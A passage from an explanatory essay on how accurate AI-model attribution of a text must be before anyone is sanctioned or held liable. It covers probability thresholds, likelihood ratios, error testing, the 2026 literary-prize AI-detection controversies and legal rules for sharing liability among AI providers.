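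A regulator faces a similar difficulty when it finds an unmarked text and suspects that the provider has broken Article 50. It can generate new outputs from the suspected system and check whether they carry marks. This could prove a breach without establishing where the original text came from.

Some contracts and workplace policies also depend on which model was used. A hospital might allow staff to use one approved system for patient letters and forbid all others for privacy reasons. If an employee admits using AI but says it was the approved system, detecting AI use can't resolve the dispute. The approved system's log probably can. If the log is complete, a search that finds no match for the letter would be stronger evidence than a classifier result that points to a forbidden model.

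In a distillation dispute, the developer of the original model has to connect a competitor's model to the original's outputs. Similar writing isn't enough to prove that connection, so the developer would also need account records or other evidence that the competitor obtained those outputs and trained on them.

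## How accurate attribution must be before anyone is held responsible

Neither US courts nor the EU's code of practice sets a maximum error rate for attribution. The accuracy needed depends on the decision, because a wrong entry in a table of statistics does far less harm than wrongly expelling a student.

### Deriving the threshold from the decision

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that model M produced a text. Compared with doing nothing, acting on the attribution brings a benefit B if it is right and a cost C if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average when

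p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + B)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In law, Urbaniak and Di Bello (2021), in *Supplement to Legal Probabilism*, plot the expected harm from both kinds of error. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful and 90% when wrongly finding against someone is nine times as harmful as wrongly clearing them.

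| Decision | C compared with B | Threshold | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a model's share of many texts | Not applicable | None for a single text | Analysts can correct for known error rates |
| Asking for drafts or logs | One ninth | 10% | Illustration, depends on effort and privacy |
| Civil liability | Equal | Just over 50% | Legal convention in common-law countries |
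| Academic or publishing sanction | 19 times | 95% | Illustration, each institution sets its own standard |
| Criminal conviction | 99 times | 99% | Illustration, courts don't generally give a number |

Under the civil standard, wrongly ordering a defendant to pay is treated as no worse than wrongly denying a claimant payment. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is often linked to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. But a 91% threshold doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If every defendant had a 92% probability of guilt, a court using this threshold would convict them all, so about 8 in 100 would be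 innocent and no guilty person would escape.

One objection is that nobody can measure C and B. The threshold depends on whose values are used, as it does in Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, which includes the patient's own valuation of harms. A school might consider a wrongful sanction three times as bad as a missed offence, which gives a threshold of 75%. A student who could lose a degree might say 50 times, which gives 98%. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but an institution that uses it has to state how many missed offences it would accept to avoid one wrongful punishment.

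Investigators can often gather more evidence before they act. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds for this choice. A doctor does nothing below the lower one, orders a test between them, and treats without testing above the upper one. Suppose a log search would settle who wrote an essay, and let K measure the effort and lost privacy it involves. Searching is better than doing nothing when p is above K ÷ B, and better than an immediate sanction when p is below 1 − K ÷ C. If B is 1, C is 19 and K is 0.1, the school should search whenever p is between 10% and 99.5%. The school would punish at 95% if no logs existed, but if it can get them, it should almost never punish without searching them first. Incomplete logs would narrow this range.

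### Screening many texts

The threshold also determines how strong the evidence must be. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that many legal standards can be stated as a minimum likelihood ratio. In this case,

likelihood ratio needed = (C ÷ B) × (odds against model M before the evidence)

Suppose a university screens 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 came from model M. A method with the rates from the earlier base-rate example, 90% detection and 1% false positives, would make 900 correct attributions and 990 wrong ones. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, about 10 attributions would be wrong and 98.9% would be correct. The table shows the highest false positive rate that each threshold allows if detection stays at 90%.

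| Threshold | Wrong attributions allowed beside 900 right ones | Highest false positive rate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,100 | 8.2% | 11 |
| 50% | 900 | 0.91% | 99 |
| 95% | 47 | 0.048% | 1,881 |
| 99% | 9 | 0.009% | 9,801 |

The method with a 1% false positive rate is accurate enough to decide whom to ask for drafts, but not to support any of the sanctions. Even asking for drafts would mean the university had to question 990 people who hadn't used M.

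It can still produce good statistics. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here the method flags 1.89% of texts, and (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) gives the correct share of 1%, even though most of the individual attributions are wrong. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the false positive rate were 1.5% and the analyst still used 1%, the estimate would be 1.56%.

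Strict standards also let some people escape responsibility. If a lower false positive rate reduced detection from 90% to 60%, the university would miss 400 of the 1,000 texts instead of 100. This loss affects only decisions that rest on the method alone. A weaker result can still justify asking for drafts, which may supply the missing evidence.

### Choosing among twenty models

In a single dispute, the number of candidate models can replace the base rate. With 20 equally likely models, the odds against any one of them are 19 to 1. A 95% probability that a particular model is the source means odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, so the likelihood ratio must be 19 × 19 = 361. For 99%, it must be 99 × 19 = 1,881.

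Other evidence can make attribution much easier. If billing records show that the consultant who wrote the bus-route briefing had access to only four of the models, the odds against each fall to 3 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 57 is enough to identify one with 95% probability. Checking which services someone could use may therefore help more than improving the classifier.

The ratio must also hold against every serious rival. Suppose the evidence favours Claude by 361 to 1 over 18 of the other models, but by only 1.12 to 1 over Kimi K3, as when a frontier model names Anthropic. The probability of Claude is then

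1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 1.12 + 18 ÷ 361) = 51%

Stronger evidence against the other 18 could never raise this above 53%.

Leaving out base rates doesn't make a judgement neutral, though some people object to them on principle because using them means judging a writer partly by what other people do. A reader who treats a 5% false positive rate as a 95% chance of guilt commits the prosecutor's fallacy, as *Legal Probabilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) calls it. In its example, blood evidence that would match 5% of unrelated people raises the probability that a suspect is the source from 1% to only 17%. When nobody knows the base rate, an expert can show the resulting probability for several plausible ones.

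### How much testing a low error rate needs

A method that makes no errors in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false positives in n independent texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that the test can't exclude at the conventional 95% confidence level. For large n, this rate is about 3 ÷ n.

Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts used by Desai and colleagues, which is where the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 comes from. At that rate, the university would get about 31 wrong results from 99,000 texts. That would meet the 95% threshold but not the 99% one. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 texts with no errors.

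The texts must also resemble those in dispute. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.01% of the same 9,687 texts, but 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram had labelled human. Desai and colleagues point out that some of those articles may have come from AI. If people wrote all of them, a 0.5% rate would produce 495 wrong results in the university's screening.

More importantly, these tests measure AI detection, not how often a method mistakes one model's writing for another's. Measuring that requires texts from each serious rival. A likelihood ratio of 361 at 90% detection requires a false positive rate below 0.25%, and showing a rate that low takes about 1,200 texts from each rival without an error. Desai and colleagues used about 75 texts per model in their attribution test. Even a perfect result on 75 texts from one rival could not rule out a false positive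 rate of 3.9%, which would lower the likelihood ratio to 23.

A method's score may look like a probability without being one, so it needs checking too. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes the usual remedy, calibration, which uses texts of known origin to convert scores into likelihood ratios. If 60% of model M's texts but only 2% of other texts score between 0.9 and 1, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 30. If 20 models were equally likely beforehand, the probability that M produced the text is then 61%, although the score could be misread as 90% or more. The paper proposes a way to get comparable results without training a separate calibration model.

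The confidence that language models report can also be unreliable. When Desai and colleagues asked models to identify the people who wrote recent public texts, Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence of the models tested but performed very poorly. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2.

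### Testing on texts edited in the same way

An error rate measured on unedited texts can be badly wrong for an edited one. In the paraphrase tests described earlier, a classifier's average likelihood ratio fell from 31 to 9 after a full paraphrase and the removal of surface cues. An investigator who used 31 for such a text would overstate the strength of the evidence more than threefold.

To get the right figure for the bus-route briefing, an investigator would have each candidate model write drafts from similar notes. People would then edit the drafts about as heavily as the consultant did, and model B would polish them. The investigator would run the attribution method on the finished texts and count how often it named model A for A's drafts and for the other models' drafts. Automatic editing is cheaper than hiring people, but it can't replace human editing in this test until someone shows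 that the two affect attribution similarly.

Often nobody knows how a text was edited, and even a small chance of a damaging edit then matters a great deal. In Armstrong's experiment, a cautious method gave a wrong name to 0.4% of original passages but to 40.8% of passages that a model had rewritten in the style of company filings. If there is a one in ten chance that a disputed passage went through similar rewriting, the chance of a wrong name is

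0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 40.8% = 4.4%

This error rate is eleven times the rate for original passages, and nearly all of the errors come from the unlikely editing history. An expert should therefore estimate the error rate for each plausible editing history, not just the most likely one.

Mikros also calls for validation that measures error and bias across diverse populations. A low average error rate could hide a much higher rate for one group of writers, especially if the test included few of them.

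### Why agreement between methods can mislead

When several methods name the same model, multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if their errors are independent. *Legal Probabilism* describes the 1968 case *People v. Collins*, in which a prosecutor multiplied the supposed frequencies of features such as a beard (1 in 10), a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10) to get odds of 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted a couple who matched the description, but California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because such features can occur together, as beards and moustaches often do.

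For two methods, the correct calculation is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second among texts that the first has already flagged

Suppose two methods each detect 90% of M's texts with a 1% false positive rate, giving each a likelihood ratio of 90. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio when both flag a text is 90 × 90 = 8,100. But if the second method also flags half of the first one's false positives, its ratio among texts the first has flagged is only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the combined ratio is 90 × 1.8 = 162. In the university's screening, a text flagged by both methods would then be M's 62% of the time, compared with 98.8% if the errors were independent.

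The three best frontier models each attribute at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. No matter how their errors overlap, all three must name Claude for at least 67% of K3's texts, so their agreement on Claude favours Claude over K3 by at most 1.5 to 1. Fable 5.2's ratio for Anthropic, averaged over models from other labs, was about 7.7. Assuming the same ratio for all three judges and multiplying would give 457, above the 361 needed for 95%.

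Asking one model repeatedly adds even less evidence. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on Reddit comments, asking for the username behind each. In every run, it correctly identified about 30% of them. If its errors had been independent, all five runs would have been wrong for about 17% of comments, but they were all wrong for 63%.

Evidence produced in different ways is more likely to have independent errors. For example, a provider's log and a style classifier are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But a watermark detector and a style classifier could share an error, because a person who quotes a page of Claude's text could trigger both.

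### When to name only the lab, or nobody

If several candidates come from one lab, the evidence may identify the lab but not the version. Suppose four of 20 equally likely models belong to lab A, and the evidence favours each of them by 100 to 1 over each of the other 16 but doesn't distinguish between the four. The probability of lab A is then 400 ÷ 416, or 96%, while each of its versions has a probability of only 24%. An honest expert would name only the lab. This will often happen with current methods, since Fable 5.2 almost never identified the exact version of a model released in 2026.

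A broader answer sometimes has to list models from different labs. If the source could be either Claude or Kimi K3, it is accurate to name both models but not to name Anthropic alone.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify naming even the lab behind the model. The passage may be too short, its editing history may be unknown, or nobody may have tested the method on a realistic rival. The list of candidates may also be incomplete. If an unlisted source has a 10% probability and the evidence can't distinguish it from model M, then M's probability can't exceed 90%, however well the method separates the listed models.

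### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

A dispute in 2026 shows how an AI detector can extend an accusation from one writer to others. In May, the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that it looked like "a 100% AI generated story", in a post reproduced in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). People shared screenshots in which the AI detector Pangram classified all of the text as AI-written, according to QOSHE's *What do the Commonwealth Writers Prize AI allegations mean for prizes* (2026). Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) reports that someone then ran Pangram on every winning story since 2012, and it flagged stories by two other writers.

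*Granta* asked Claude about a story's authorship. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), reported Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also pointed to passages that didn't fit this conclusion. Rausing warned that Claude's criticism might itself reflect bias, and wrote that "perhaps we never will know" the truth.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, initially relied on its judging process and the winners' statements that they had not used AI. It then spent a month on a review. Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) explains that the Foundation interviewed all the regional winners, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It used no AI tools, partly because of concerns about the writers' consent. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied AI had not written the winning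 stories. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported that Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June.

The tools' results were a reason to ask for drafts, but they didn't settle whether Nazir had used AI. Pangram's 100% was an estimate of how much of the story was AI text, not the probability that Pangram was right. Claude's "almost certainly" came without an error rate for that kind of story. The drafts and interviews provided evidence about how Nazir wrote the story, which neither tool could examine. Nobody has measured how often such reviews reach the wrong result, but this one considered far more evidence about the individual case than the tools did.

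The tools also did not show which model was responsible. Lovelace reports in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* that some accusers claimed Nazir had used ChatGPT. Pangram labels text as human, mixed or AI but does not name a model, so even a correct result would not have supported that claim.

Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was "not naive, but just a few months early", because frontier models now match specialised detectors. Their results make the method more credible in general, but most of the models they highlight came out after May, and low error rates across thousands of texts can't show that an earlier answer about one story was right. They also note that the author was cleared.

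The winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, faced a similar accusation. Pangram flagged almost all of his story, and *The Atlantic* published an article saying that it seemed to be AI. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the prize's investigators studied his drafts and timestamps, found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and upheld the award. *The Atlantic* defended its article by saying that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as human. That check is sensible, but 25 correct results are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 11%. Much larger tests suggest a far lower rate, though mostly on other kinds of writing.

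Both cases suggest that a public accusation needs nearly as much evidence as a sanction. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still trust the Pangram score over the investigation. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) argues that clearance didn't restore confidence across the publishing industry, since *Granta* had ended its partnership with the prize. Much of the cost C therefore comes from the accusation itself, and a later finding of innocence doesn't remove it. A private request for drafts harms the writer much less.

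Even a detector with equal error rates for every group will harm one group more if people mainly use it to check that group's writers, because only the writers they check can be falsely accused. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English writing, whereas a 2023 study of earlier detectors found some. But NPR also notes that all the authors accused in the year's literary scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called the pattern of accusations racist.

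### Liability when the source stays uncertain

Suppose an anonymous website publishes dangerous AI-written medical advice, and nothing in the text shows which model wrote it. If lab A's models write 60% of all such advice, there is a 60% chance that A is the source. A simple reading of the civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not, would then make A pay in every such case, including the 40% that other labs caused.

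Philosophers call this the problem of naked statistical evidence. *Legal Probabilism* describes scenarios in which general statistics make liability very probable, yet a verdict still seems unjustified. Critics conclude that a high probability isn't enough for legal proof. One reply is to require both a high enough probability and evidence about the particular text, such as a watermark or a log entry. But an injured person who couldn't find such evidence would then receive nothing, even if all the possible sources had behaved badly. Courts have dealt with similar problems in other areas, and their solutions could be adapted to AI.

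In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, holding each hunter responsible unless he could show that he hadn't caused the injury. The rule suits AI attribution best when two known providers have both breached a duty and one of their models must have caused the harm. The case for it is much weaker when only one provider did anything wrong, because an innocent company could have to pay. It is also hard to apply when the source could be any of thousands of models, since most of the providers that might be responsible would not be in court.

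Once a claimant has shown that a provider is a plausible source, a court could shift only the burden of proof to the provider. This makes sense because the provider holds the logs and would have a good defence if an independent search of them found no match.

The objection to shifting the burden of proof to providers is that some honest ones can't clear themselves. A company that deletes its logs to protect users' privacy would have nothing to search, and the developer of an open model never receives the outputs that people generate on their own computers. The shift could therefore favour closed services that store everything. A court could reduce this problem by accepting other evidence, such as tests showing that the model rarely gives the disputed advice, and by not treating routine deletion before a dispute as suspicious.

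California's Supreme Court adopted market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug given to pregnant women that was later linked to cancer in their daughters. About 200 companies had made DES, and by the time the daughters became ill, many of them couldn't identify which company had supplied their mothers. The court allowed a claimant to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the drug the claimant's mother took.

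Over many cases, a proportional rule can make each company pay for roughly the harm it caused. If A's models caused 60 of 100 equal injuries that nobody can trace, A pays for 60, instead of all 100 under the simple reading of the civil standard. DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, but AI models differ in how often they do harm. Suppose model A gives 60% of the answers and one in a million is dangerous, while model B gives 40% and six in a million are dangerous. A then causes only 20% of the harm, so using its market share would triple what it pays. A fair rule would have to weight each model's share by its measured risk, and could adjust the shares further using any evidence from the text.

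Open models can leave victims only partly compensated. If people running these models privately caused 20% of the harm, and there is no company to sue for that share, claimants can recover at most 80%. Making the other companies cover the rest would compensate victims in full, but those companies would be paying for harm they probably didn't cause.

**Responsibility of the deployer.** A court can avoid the attribution problem by holding responsible whoever chose to use or publish the output, much as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. Cebrian and colleagues consider identifying the source model a crucial step in an investigation, but they too place ultimate accountability with people. The deployer usually knows which model it used, can check the output before publishing it, and can keep a record.

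Holding the deployer liable could let providers escape the consequences of defective models, unless the deployer can recover its costs from the provider when the model was at fault. The provider would then still have a reason to improve the model. The deployer would have to identify the model to recover its costs, but it can do so from its own records. Insurance could help small businesses that may be unable to pay large claims. Neither recovery nor insurance helps when the deployer is anonymous, as in the medical example, so a court might still need one of the rules for sharing liability among providers.

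These rules work because money can be divided in proportion to probability, but an expulsion or a conviction can't be. For these penalties, making the accused prove their innocence would also punish honest writers who kept no drafts. A school that remains unsure after seeing the drafts can ask the student to explain the essay in person, or set a new task under supervision. If the probability is still below the threshold, the school should not impose the sanction.
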